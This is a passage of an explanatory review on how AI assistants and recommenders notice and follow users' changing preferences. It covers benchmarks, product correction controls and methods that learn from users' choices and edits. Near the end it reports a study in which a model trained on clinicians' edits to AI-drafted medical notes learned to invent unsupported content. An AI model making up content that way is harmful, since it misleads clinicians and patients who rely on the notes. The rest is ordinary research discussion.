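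When a preference had changed, the old one usually appeared among the four wrong replies. If models erred at random, they would pick it in 25% of their wrong answers. All 25 models picked it more often than that, in 29.2% of wrong answers on average. Li and colleagues conclude that recalling what a user said and identifying what the user wants now are separate abilities, and that current models lack the second.

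The main results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Models averaged 25.1% correct on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty had nothing to do with change. The share of wrong answers that matched the old preference also depended on which model had written the conversations. It was 38.2% for conversations written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% for those written by two other models, which is about the chance rate. But it was 54.3% under a looser filter that let in easier questions. Models do seem to fall back on old preferences, but we can't tell from these figures how often they would do so with real users.

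A person can often guess the new preference from the event. Annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, and their majority vote matched the intended answer on 87% of 60 questions. But only about one event in six changed preferences in the human survey, so an agent that revised its user model after every life event would usually be wrong. If Ruth mentions a promotion, her assistant has reason to check whether she still wants long briefings, but hardly enough to shorten them.

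### One added sentence

Li and colleagues then tested what a correction would add. They used 200 questions and two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For each question, they cut the history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. This shrank the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. The models did no better with the short version than with the full history, so the length of the history was not limiting their performance.

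Next, the researchers added one sentence to the user's messages about the event. It followed a template in which the user said their preference had changed after the event and stated what they now wanted for that kind of help. Accuracy rose from 27% to 49% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 69% for Gemini 4 Argon.

For 195 of the questions, they also tried two other sentences. One paraphrased the new preference without using any of the main words in its name. The other mentioned the event again but then added something irrelevant, that the user had cleared out her email inbox.

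| Added to the relevant conversations | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 57.9% |
| Sentence naming the new preference | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Paraphrase that doesn't name it | 44.6% | 64.6% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 27.2% | 62.6% |

With GPT-6 Astra, the paraphrase worked almost as well as the exact name. The result for Gemini 4 Argon is much less clear, because the model's gain from the paraphrase was within the margin of error and the paraphrase beat the sentence about the inbox by only two points, or four questions.

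This is encouraging for users who don't know a system's vocabulary. Instead of asking for a "step-by-step action plan", the restaurant owner could say something like "Tell me what to do first, and then what comes after that." But an AI model wrote paraphrases like this from a record of the correct answer, so they were never hedged, incomplete or wrong. Ruth's "a bit much today" leaves out what there was too much of, and "shorter, please" names the wrong feature. To find out how models handle corrections like hers, researchers would have to collect them from people whose preferences had changed, or at least write some that leave out or misstate part of the preference.

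The added sentence may have helped partly because it said something had changed. In 91 of the 200 questions, the user had already expressed the new preference in a later conversation, yet adding the sentence still raised accuracy on these questions by 16 points for GPT-6 Astra and 10 for Gemini 4 Argon. A separate experiment with the 25 older models also suggests this. When the researchers rewrote the users' messages to state every preference outright, old and new, accuracy on changed preferences rose by only about one point, and the old preference made up a larger share of the wrong answers. However, some of those histories never express the new preference, so the rewriting would have made only the old one clearer. Still, Ruth would probably do better to write "I used to like the background, but now I want only what's new" than to write only the second half.

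A clear statement was often not enough to correct the model's choice. GPT-6 Astra had picked the old preference on 76 questions before the researchers added the sentence, and it got only 33 of these right afterwards. In some of the remaining errors, the model may have followed the correction but failed to identify which reply fit it. When the two models read single replies and named the preference each one reflected, they were right about 82% of the time.

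### Why searching the history did not help

Most agents can't read a user's whole history before every task, so they search it for relevant passages or keep notes. For the questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues tried four ways of choosing ten messages to give the model in place of the full history. One looked for messages that shared words with the question, two compared embeddings to find messages with a similar meaning, and one took the latest messages.

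All of the methods made every model worse. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Scores fell because a message about a fire or a new job doesn't mention how someone likes to be encouraged, so it doesn't resemble a question about encouragement. The word-matching method found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

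Taking notes didn't help either. GPT-4.1 was about as accurate with Mem0, which keeps short entries about the user, as with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were told to write notes on the short histories and record any preference that had changed and why. They then worked only from these notes, which left out any change the model had missed. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% with its notes and 27% with the conversations, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 42% with its notes and 58% with the conversations.

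All of these results concern changes the user didn't state. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested both stated and unstated changes. They built 200 simulated users from records of real social media activity, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. In one task, the system had to answer a question after a preference changed or a short-lived interest ended. In another, the user told the platform's AI to show more or less of a topic, and the system had to rank posts accordingly one, three and seven days later. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores out of 100.

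| What GPT-5.5 could use | Tracking changed preferences | Following a "more" or "less" request |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Running text summary | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| Mem0 | 56.9 | 75.6 |

The two columns are scored differently, so only the gaps within each column are comparable. Mem0 was 16 points behind the full history at tracking changes, but only two points behind when the user had made a request. This fits the idea that storage preserves an explicit correction better than a hint. The text summary did better than the full history at tracking changes, unlike the notes in *HorizonBench*. A likely reason is that these users' changes showed up in many repeated actions, which a summary can capture, whereas a *HorizonBench* user might mention the crucial event only once.

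Search can also fail after the user has made a correction. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' memories, points out that an outdated entry can stay highly relevant to a request, so the system keeps retrieving it. If Ruth asks for a briefing, the old entry "prefers long, detailed briefings" still matches her request. Deleting every outdated entry would be too crude, because some remain true as records of the past. If Ruth asks for a briefing "like the old ones", her assistant might need to know that she once liked long briefings.

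One change can also make several entries outdated at once. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents recognise this when nobody has linked the entries. Suppose Ruth's notes say that she buys supplies for a dialysis unit, and she later mentions that the unit has moved to another hospital group. *STALE*'s three kinds of test would work roughly like this in her case. The first asks whether she still buys for the unit. The second asks a question that wrongly assumes she does, such as which dialysis supplies to reorder, and checks whether the agent accepts the assumption. The third has the agent write something, such as her next briefing, and checks whether it takes the move into account. An agent could pass the first test and still write a briefing that ignores the move.

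### When the old instruction is still in view

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, studied the more direct case, in which the user explicitly reverses an earlier statement. Their test, ICF-Bench, has about 2,000 conversations in which a model must disregard some of what it has read and keep the rest. Models did well when there was nothing to disregard but had considerable difficulty when there was. These results and GPT-6 Astra's remaining errors in *HorizonBench* suggest that a clear correction doesn't reliably stop a model from using an earlier statement that is still in its context.

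Models may also drop an instruction because they have other tasks to do at the same time. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models formatting instructions together with other tasks, which reduced compliance with the instructions to between 67% and 87%. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added a sentence at the end reminding the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. An assistant could do the same by repeating Ruth's correction next to each morning's request, instead of leaving it in a profile at the top of a long input.

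An agent that shops or books travel must also turn a preference into a series of actions. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents order deliveries, use local services and book trips for 56 simulated users whose preferences changed over time. In one version, the researchers gave the agents each user's true preferences, which is the best that any correction could achieve. The DeepSeek models still averaged 52.7 out of 100 and the Claude models 51.2.

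Some failures came from misusing tools. But when Chen and his co-authors had an AI model sort the errors of two DeepSeek models, most concerned preferences. The agents misread what the user wanted, or ignored it and chose whatever was popular or highly rated. Repeating a correction would help only if the agent had lost it, but a user who sees such a choice can't easily tell whether the agent has lost her correction or still has it and isn't using it.

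### Editing a written profile

A user can also edit the stored text itself. Radlinski and colleagues hoped in 2022 that people would do this with natural-language profiles. A recommender that uses such a profile usually works in three steps. First, a language model writes a short description of the user from her past ratings or purchases. The user may then edit the description. Finally, the system compares the description with each item and ranks the items. Either a language model scores them, or the system measures how close the embeddings of the two texts are.

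In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) measured how far editing a user's written profile moves films in a system's ranking. They had Llama 3.1 8B write profiles from real people's film ratings, and added a sentence to each, such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies." The edits covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies. The system ranked 50 films that fitted the topic and 50 that didn't, before and after each edit.

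Like Spangher and colleagues, they scored a ranking by comparing items in pairs. Each pair had a fitting film and a non-fitting one, and the score was the share of pairs in which the fitting film ranked higher. Multiplying a change in this share by 50 gives the number of non-fitting films that a typical fitting film moves above or below. The table reports this number.

| Edits and ranking method | "Show more": films overtaken | "Show less": films fallen behind |
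|---|---|---|
| All topics, scored by a language model | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Genres only | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Content warnings only | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| All topics, with each film labelled for the topic | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| All topics, ranked by embeddings | 3.2 | −2.4 |

Edits usually moved films in the right direction, but not far. After a request for less of something, a typical film of that kind dropped only one or two places in a ranking with 50 others. Asking for no films in which the dog dies moved such films by only about a twentieth of a place.

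The warnings worked so badly because the system normally received only each film's title and a short description, which rarely mention what happens to the dog. When Zhou and colleagues labelled every film for the topic (fourth row), requests to avoid something became about six times as effective. The system could interpret the edit but had lacked the information to identify which films it applied to. A model larger than Llama 3.1 8B would have more information about films, but the same problem arises with other subjects. Ruth's request to leave out background she has already read is clear, yet an assistant can follow it only if it keeps track of what she has read.

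The minus sign in the last row means that requests to see less of something led to more of it. An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so a profile containing "does not want Mystery movies" is closer to mystery films than one that never mentions them.

Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, found the same difficulty with dislikes. They had a language model edit people's profiles by adding a topic, deleting every reference to one, or turning a like into a dislike. Deleting references to a film genre clearly reduced its share of the top 20 recommendations. Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" did so consistently only when the researchers had trained the system on profiles that included dislikes. If the system had been trained only on profiles with likes, a user who wants less horror would do better to delete mentions of it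 from her profile than to write that she dislikes it, and she would have no way of knowing this.

Corrections also had less effect on very common categories. About half the films in the catalogue used by Öncel and colleagues count as drama, and many of those also belong to other genres, so adding or removing drama made less difference. In *SteerEval*, requests to see more of a genre also had the least effect for drama.

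An edit can change the ratings a system predicts while barely changing what it recommends. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt a 2024 recommender that predicts how many stars a user would give a film. When they replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers, predicted ratings rose by about the same small amount for romance, action and crime films. The share of crime films in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%.

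To see how this can happen, split the predicted rating of film *i* by user *u* into three parts:

$$\hat{y}_{ui}=a_u+b_i+c_{ui}$$

Here $a_u$ is how generously the user rates films in general, $b_i$ is how highly people rate the film in general, and $c_{ui}$ is how well the film suits that user. Only $c_{ui}$ can rank films differently for different users, and it accounted for just 16% of the variation in predicted ratings. Editing the profile mostly changed $a_u$, which adds the same amount to every film's predicted rating.

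Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training, not the written profile. The system learned from films that people had chosen to watch and review, so it saw few examples of a film that was wrong for someone. It was barely better than chance at picking out a film a user had liked when that film was mixed with 99 she had never reviewed, although a simpler system trained to rank films did well. They tested only a few hand-written profiles, but the result suggests a wider problem with editable profiles: a page may show users an accurate description and let them change it, even though the system hardly uses that description.

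### Edits made by software and edits made by people

In all three studies, researchers or language models made the edits, and each edit named one topic and one direction of change. Real edits are more complicated. For example, some of the people who revised their old statements for Kirk and colleagues added exceptions. *SteerEval* doesn't show how well a recommender would follow an edit with an exception, such as "no horror, unless my brother is visiting."

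Unlike software that is given the topic, people also have to find the right words. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an AI wrote better instructions from people's choices than the people wrote themselves. The published results therefore probably overstate what ordinary users would achieve with one edit. But the tests allowed only one attempt, whereas a real user can look at the new recommendations and try again.

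In *SteerEval*, the edit that worked best was having a language model rewrite the whole profile. This moved films further than adding a sentence at the end, perhaps because it removed older text that contradicted the new preference. It would also be the most work to do by hand, because the user would have to reread everything and find each sentence that no longer held. Ruth would be more likely to add a line at the bottom and leave "prefers long, detailed briefings" in place.

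These tests also count an edit as a success if the ranking moves the way the text asks, whether or not the person would like the result. Zhou and colleagues assigned the topics to people who hadn't asked for any change. They did check how the edits affected the ranking of the film each person watched next. Before a "show more" edit, that film ranked about 21st on average among the 50 that fitted the topic, where chance would put it at about 25th. After the edit, it ranked between 24th and 25th. They regard this shift as small, and it comes from only 100 trials. But if it holds up, asking for more mysteries removed most of the system's small advantage over chance in predicting which mysteries that person would choose.

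## Correction controls in products people use

Users can correct a product only through the controls its company provides. For years, most of these controls were buttons. Several large services now let people describe what they want in words, but hardly anyone outside the companies has tested how well this works.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, an audit of YouTube's buttons for rejecting a recommendation. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group. Mozilla then used a model trained on human judgments to check whether later recommendations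 resembled the rejected videos.

Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints. This defence is reasonable in some cases, since a person who rejects one football video may still like football.

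Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a much better result for the same button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Both findings could be right, because the automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and gave YouTube no conflicting signals, whereas a real person may reject a video and later watch a similar one.

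Even a working button conveys very little. YouTube can't determine from a click on "Not interested" whether the problem is the subject, the presenter or the length, just as Ruth's assistant can't determine why she closed a briefing halfway through.

### Requests that expire on Threads

Meta added a written control to Threads, its text-based social network, in February 2026. A user types "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what she wants to see more or less of, and her feed adjusts for three days (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, Meta, 2026). In Meta's examples, she asks for more posts about a live basketball game or fewer about a TV show she hasn't caught up on.

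The user has to say what she wants without first seeing what Threads has inferred about her tastes. She can get around this by reposting someone else's request, which applies it to her own feed. A person who would never have thought to ask for "fewer arguments, more people mending furniture" might recognise it at once as what she wanted. But the requests are public, and people may have good reasons not to announce that they want fewer posts about pregnancy or their employer.

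In June 2026 Meta added Your Algo, a private version of Dear Algo that works alongside it. Users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026).

A time limit suits an emerging preference because the user can try a change without committing to it. Ruth might need about a week of briefings without repeated background to find out whether repetition was what bothered her. But if her preference has changed for good, the old briefings return whenever the request expires. Keeping one request going for a year would take about 122 posts on Dear Algo, or 52 seven-day requests on Your Algo. A lapsed request also doesn't show whether the user disliked the result or forgot to renew.

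When Dear Algo launched, the marketing news site PPC Land noted that Meta had not disclosed how much weight a request gets against other signals, how the system handles conflicting requests, or whether requests affect a user's long-term profile. If requests don't affect the profile, it could still list baseball as an interest after a user had asked for less baseball every three days for a year.

### Instagram's list of topics

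Instagram's Your Algorithm first shows the user a summary of the interests the system has inferred and uses for her recommendations. She can then type topics she wants more or less of, or add new ones. One summary, reproduced in Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025), began "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation". The control covered only short videos when it launched in December 2025, and reached the main feed in June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) mentions no expiry date for the user's choices.

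Users may not know what a label like "sports hype" covers. Instagram shows sample videos for some categories, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Enables More User Control Over Reels Feed*. TikTok has had sliders for broad topics since 2024, and a button next to each one shows a short definition of the topic, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

Since June, Instagram has also labelled some posts with the interest behind them, such as "From Running", and a user can tap the label to change her preferences. This seems a better prompt than a settings page, because she sees Instagram's guess about her interests when the result may be annoying her. Ruth might never look through her settings, but she would probably notice the line "Included because you like detail" above the background section of her briefing.

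The main limitation is that users can correct only topics. Someone who still likes cooking but has tired of fast editing has no option to select. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in June that the company was working on letting users request people, "moods or vibes" and types of content, according to a copy of his post at the Civic Tech Field Guide.

Many users already know what they want, and their preferences aren't always about topics. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that when Mosseri previewed new versions of the control later that month, the most popular comments asked Instagram to show people posts from the accounts they follow. Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings from March 2026, already includes a feed of followed accounts in date order. The commenters easily put their preference into words, though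 they may not have known about this feed or may have wanted it to be the default.

### Instructions and memory in chat assistants

Custom instructions in ChatGPT require the most effort from users, who start with an empty field. But they can express preferences that a list of topics can't, including ones about style and ones with exceptions. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. The instructions have no expiry date. The page says in one place that edits apply to existing conversations and in another that they apply only to future ones.

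ChatGPT shows users a summary of its memory, which they can correct by highlighting a passage and typing a correction, or by entering one in a separate field. Some answers also list the chats, files or saved memories that influenced them, and users may be able to mark a source as not relevant. OpenAI cautions that both the summary and this list may be incomplete. Choosing another option, "Don't mention this again", makes the assistant bring something up less often, but doesn't delete the source or tell the assistant what is now true.

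OpenAI used to leave more of this work to users. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes the company as admitting that saved memories could contradict one another, as in "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Automatic updates may save users from correcting the summary, but any correction they do make becomes part of a text that the system will keep rewriting.

When a user corrects a topic Claude has stored, the correction applies from their next conversation. Anthropic says Claude doesn't store health information by default, so if a traveller writes "no more long layovers, my back can't take it", Claude may not save the reason. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive.

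Google's Gemini also lets users write down what it should remember, in settings or by asking during a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Removing something Gemini learned from a connected service, such as Gmail, is harder. Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the service. Someone who wants Gemini to forget a hobby it found in her email would then lose everything else Gemini could do with her email. She can switch personalisation off for one chat, but it comes back on in the next.

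| Control | What the user has to put into words | Shows its own guess first | When the correction expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo | A request in a public post, unless she reposts someone else's | No | After three days |
| Your Algo | A topic to see more or less of | No | After one, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm | A topic, which may already be on the list | Yes | No date given |
| ChatGPT custom instructions | The whole instruction | No | When the user changes it |
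| ChatGPT memory summary | What is wrong with a passage, or what is missing | Yes, in part | No date given, but the system keeps revising the summary |
| Claude memory | An edit to a stored topic, or a remark in chat | Yes | No date given |
| Gemini saved information | What it should remember | No | No date given |

### Writing a request or finding a mistake

Finding a mistake in a list should be easier than writing a request from scratch. The studies by Bond and colleagues and by Reilly and Doherty suggest that people can recognise more than they can produce, though neither involved an AI system's guesses about a user.

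A list also makes it easy to agree too quickly, as many PRISM participants did when they agreed with their old statements and then edited them. Instagram's page and ChatGPT's summary both invite changes, which is an advantage.

Users can spot only the kinds of mistakes that a list can show. If Ruth's assistant displays "Reads a daily briefing on medical supplies", she has nothing to correct because the entry is true, but the list doesn't show her problem with repeated background. "Prefers long, detailed briefings" would give her a better chance of noticing the problem, though she might then blame the length instead of the repetition. The list's wording can also influence how users word their corrections, much as the dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study began asking for features they had just seen in an AI's answers.

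An empty text field doesn't limit a user the way a list does, but it gives her no help either. Instagram and ChatGPT offer both, which seems sensible, but neither Meta nor OpenAI has published a comparison of what users manage to correct with each.

### Company figures and users' complaints

The published figures for ChatGPT's memory come from OpenAI's internal tests. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the rate at which ChatGPT followed users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The new system still failed to follow preferences more than a quarter of the time.

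OpenAI describes checking whether the assistant suggests vegetarian meals to someone who has said she is vegetarian, and whether it recognises that a trip has ended. Neither check shows whether a user can find an outdated preference in the summary and fix it.

*Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes one user's attempt to edit a memory summary. The field was labelled "Ask a Question or Update", and the user couldn't tell whether typing in it would change the summary or only ask the assistant a question. Nothing in the summary appeared to change. This is one person's report, and the cause may have been a delay, since OpenAI warns that updates can take time. In another thread, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user who had treated saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" found the move to an automatic summary very disruptive.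 People who know exactly what they want an assistant to do may lose some control when the system writes the summary of them.

Meta's announcements of the Threads and Instagram controls include no test results, so they don't show whether the controls work better than the systems in *SteerEval*, where editing a written profile usually moved films only a few places. Outside researchers could run an audit much like Mozilla's, in which one group's requests go through and another's are discarded without their knowledge, but they would also have to decide what counts as success when someone requests a mood.

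### Why few people might use them

The companies' announcements don't give the number of people who use these controls either. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026) predicts that "people won't use it, of course", because they prefer convenience, and suggests that Meta is counting on this. The prediction may be right, but the article gives no usage figures.

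The closest evidence is a survey about YouTube's "Not interested" button. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44% didn't know the button existed. Of those who did, about 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Roughly 54% of the whole group had therefore not used it, and about four-fifths of these non-users didn't know about it. For this button, ignorance explains far more of the non-use than indifference does. The results could be quite different for a control that requires typing, since pressing a button takes almost no effort and no words.

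Suppose one of these companies did publish a usage figure. It would still be hard to interpret. The share of people who use a control, $u$, can be written as

$$u=d\times k\times w\times b$$

where $d$ is the share of users with something to correct, $k$ is the share of those who know about the control, $w$ is the share of those who can put the correction into words, and $b$ is the share of those who then bother. Take $k$ as 0.56, from the YouTube survey, and invent the rest. If only one user in ten has anything to correct, but everyone who knows about the control can word the correction and bothers to, then

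$$u=0.10\times0.56\times1\times1=5.6\%$$

If half of all users have something to correct, but only 40% of those who know about the control can word the correction and half of those bother, then

$$u=0.50\times0.56\times0.40\times0.50=5.6\%$$

The first company has mostly satisfied users and the second has a serious problem, yet their usage figures are identical. Even this comparison leaves out people like the Instagram commenters, who can state a preference that the control doesn't accept.

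Design changes could help separate these explanations. The versions Mosseri previewed in June would open Your Algorithm with a pull-down gesture and put "more" and "less" buttons under each video. If people who never opened the settings page start typing topics once the control is in front of them, they probably hadn't known about it or had found it too much effort to reach. If they press the buttons and still type nothing, some of them may have had a preference they couldn't put into words, though others will have found the buttons quicker.

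## Correcting an agent by choosing, editing or answering questions

A user who presses "less" and types nothing may have preferences she hasn't expressed. An agent can learn more by asking her to choose between two versions, looking at the changes she makes to its work, or asking her questions. With these methods, she doesn't have to describe her preferences fully, or sometimes at all, but the agent has to interpret her response.

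### Choosing between two versions

Suppose Ruth's assistant writes Tuesday's briefing in a long and a short version and asks which she would rather read. To learn from her answer, it needs a rule that links choices to preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is the formula that psychologists use to recover attribute weights from choices, with $\beta$ set to 1:

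$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}$$

Score a long briefing 1 and a short one −1, so that they differ by 2, and let the value $V$ of each be its score times a weight $w$. If Ruth still likes long briefings, $w$ is 1. If her taste has reversed, $w$ is −1. Her chance of choosing the short version is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2}}\approx 12\% \;\text{ if } w=1 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 88\% \;\text{ if } w=-1$$

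She is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to choose a short briefing if her taste has reversed. The assistant starts out 95% sure that she likes long briefings, or odds of 19 to 1, and each short briefing she chooses divides those odds by 7.4.

| Short choices so far | Odds that she still likes long briefings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.35 to 1 | 26% |

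Two answers are enough here because the assistant began only 95% sure that she prefers long briefings. Suppose it had wrongly counted each of the 500 long briefings she opened as slight evidence for that preference, treating each opening as, say, 1.05 times likelier if she likes them long. She would then have to choose the short version 13 times to outweigh that evidence.

The assistant has also considered only two possibilities. If Ruth has no preference yet, she will pick the short version about half the time, so she has a one in four chance of picking it twice in a row. The assistant would then assign a 74% probability to a reversal that hadn't happened.

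Some methods need fewer questions because they treat each answer as more reliable. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, a system designed to pick the best of 20 or 40 candidate responses. It assumes that the user's choices are free of error, so after each one it discards all the weights inconsistent with it. It then compares the candidate it currently ranks highest with the one that could still beat it by the most. If Ruth chose a short response just once, the assistant's belief in her old taste would fall from 95% to zero. This would save questions if she meant it, but it would be a mistake if she was only in a hurry that morning.

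A worse problem arises when features go together. Suppose the short briefings are also less formal. With a weight $w_L$ on length and $w_F$ on formality, and a difference of 2 on each, the gap in value is

$$V_{\text{short}}-V_{\text{long}}=-2\,(w_L+w_F)$$

Only the sum of the weights affects Ruth's choices. She chooses the short version 88% of the time whether she is tired of length ($w_L=-1$, $w_F=0$) or of formality ($w_L=0$, $w_F=-1$), so the assistant couldn't tell which it was even from a thousand such choices. It would probably attribute her choices to length, because it set out to test length.

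A better pair would set a short formal briefing against a long informal one. Someone tired of length picks the short one 88% of the time, while someone tired of formality picks it only 12% of the time. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) automates this by choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the one whose answer should most reduce the system's uncertainty. If the two explanations are equally likely to begin with, the answer to the original pair gives no information about which is right. The answer to the better pair gives about 0.47 bits, where one bit would settle the question. But the system can only separate features its designer has listed, so if the designer leaves out repetition, no pair will be built to test it.

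Some preferences don't show up in single comparisons. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people's priorities for automated decisions, such as whom to spare in an accident. Someone may want a rule that doesn't put most of the harm on one group. What this implies for one accident depends on what the rule does in all the others, so a question about a single accident can't capture it. Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme priorities of this kind can't be detected from such choices, however many a researcher collects. Ruth's dislike of repetition is similar, because whether a paragraph belongs in Tuesday's briefing depends on what was in Monday's. Comparing two Tuesday briefings would reveal her dislike only if she had Monday's in mind.

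Flanigan and Si also object to forcing an answer. A person may be torn between two things she cares about, or may not care either way, and a forced choice records either state as a preference. In their simulations, letting people report that they couldn't decide greatly reduced the number of questions needed. This option seems easy to add and sensible for an emerging preference. If Ruth answered "I can't choose", the assistant would know not to treat her taste as settled.

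### Learning from edits

Ruth could also skip the questions and edit the briefing herself. If she deletes two paragraphs of background, she improves the briefing for herself and also shows what she minds without describing it.

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) present CIPHER, a system that infers written preferences from a user's edits. When a user changes a draft substantially, CIPHER prompts a language model to infer a preference that would explain the changes and stores it with a record of the document. For the next task, it retrieves the preferences stored with the most similar documents, merges them and adds them to the model's instructions. The user can read and correct these preferences.

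Across 200 tasks with a simulated user, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. A version that continually inferred one preference for all documents, instead of a separate one for each type, required 20% more editing of summaries than no learning at all. Ruth would have the same trouble if her assistant applied her cuts to the contract reviews.

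The written preferences were less accurate than the reduction in editing suggests. In the version that reduced email editing the most, the inferred description was closer to the correct preference than to any of three alternatives only 36% of the time, against 25% by chance. The preferences for different kinds of email overlapped, so a description could be useful without matching the right one best. Still, an agent's work can improve while its description of the user's preferences is largely wrong, and the user would then be reading and approving that description.

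Results with real people were much less encouraging. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had 30 people edit ten AI-written summaries to suit either children or busy managers. Some worked with a system that kept a written list of inferred preferences, some with one that saw their last five edits, and some with one that learned nothing. Simulated users benefited from both kinds of learning after a single edit. Among the real participants, only the eight with the written list changed less by the end, and they mostly just cut sentences, perhaps from fatigue. Gröner and Chiou concluded that the learning brought no real benefit.

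The system recorded that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but not how long the summaries had been or should be, and later ones got no shorter. It also recorded little about which parts people had removed or why. The study is small, left out the retrieval step that CIPHER relies on, and excluded more than half of the people who started. But the same failure is likely with Ruth, because any system that didn't compare her deletions with the previous day's briefing would treat them as a wish for brevity.

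A system can learn different things from the same edit, depending on how it interprets the edit. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three interpretations. The system can treat the edited text as a target to imitate, treat it as better than the original, or use the amount of editing to measure how bad the draft was. Suppose Ruth deletes one repeated paragraph but leaves for a meeting before deleting four others. If the assistant imitates her version, it learns to keep those four. If it treats her version as better than the original, it correctly learns only that removing one repeated paragraph improved the draft.

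The comparison reading connects edits to the Bradley-Terry rule. For a request $x$, let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the chance that a user changes draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ be the chance that an ideal system would write $y$. Misra and colleagues assume that

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

One assumption is that people edit towards a better text more often than away from it, in proportion to how much better it is. If this holds, pairs of original and edited drafts follow the Bradley-Terry model, so a system can learn from them as if the user had chosen between the two.

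They tested the idea with simulated users. Thorough editors corrected everything they disliked, while partial editors corrected only some of it each time. The table shows how much editing the summaries needed after training, as a fraction of their length.

| How the system learned | From thorough editors | From partial editors |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitated the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
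| Preferred the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Did both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked well only when the editing was thorough. Combining imitation with comparison worked best for summaries, but it did worse than comparison alone for emails with partial editors, which most busy people presumably are. The training also used 20,000 edited summaries, and Ruth, at one briefing every weekday, would need almost 80 years to produce that many. Retraining a model this way therefore suits preferences that many users share, and a single user's edits are more practical as evidence for a short written rule.

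Not every edit expresses a preference. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 medical visits for which clinicians had corrected notes drafted by an AI product. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained information the AI had no access to, such as a new laboratory result. In their experiments with semi-synthetic edits, a model trained on all the changes learned to make up this kind of content. If Ruth adds a line about a supplier's phone call, her assistant should not infer that she likes to read about phone calls or start inventing them.

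Jeong and colleagues largely prevented this by removing unsupported edits before training. They also removed "personal" edits, such as a clinician's taste for bullet points, because they wanted a model that suited everyone. An assistant adapting to one person would have to keep the personal edits and discard many of the others.

### Answering the agent's questions

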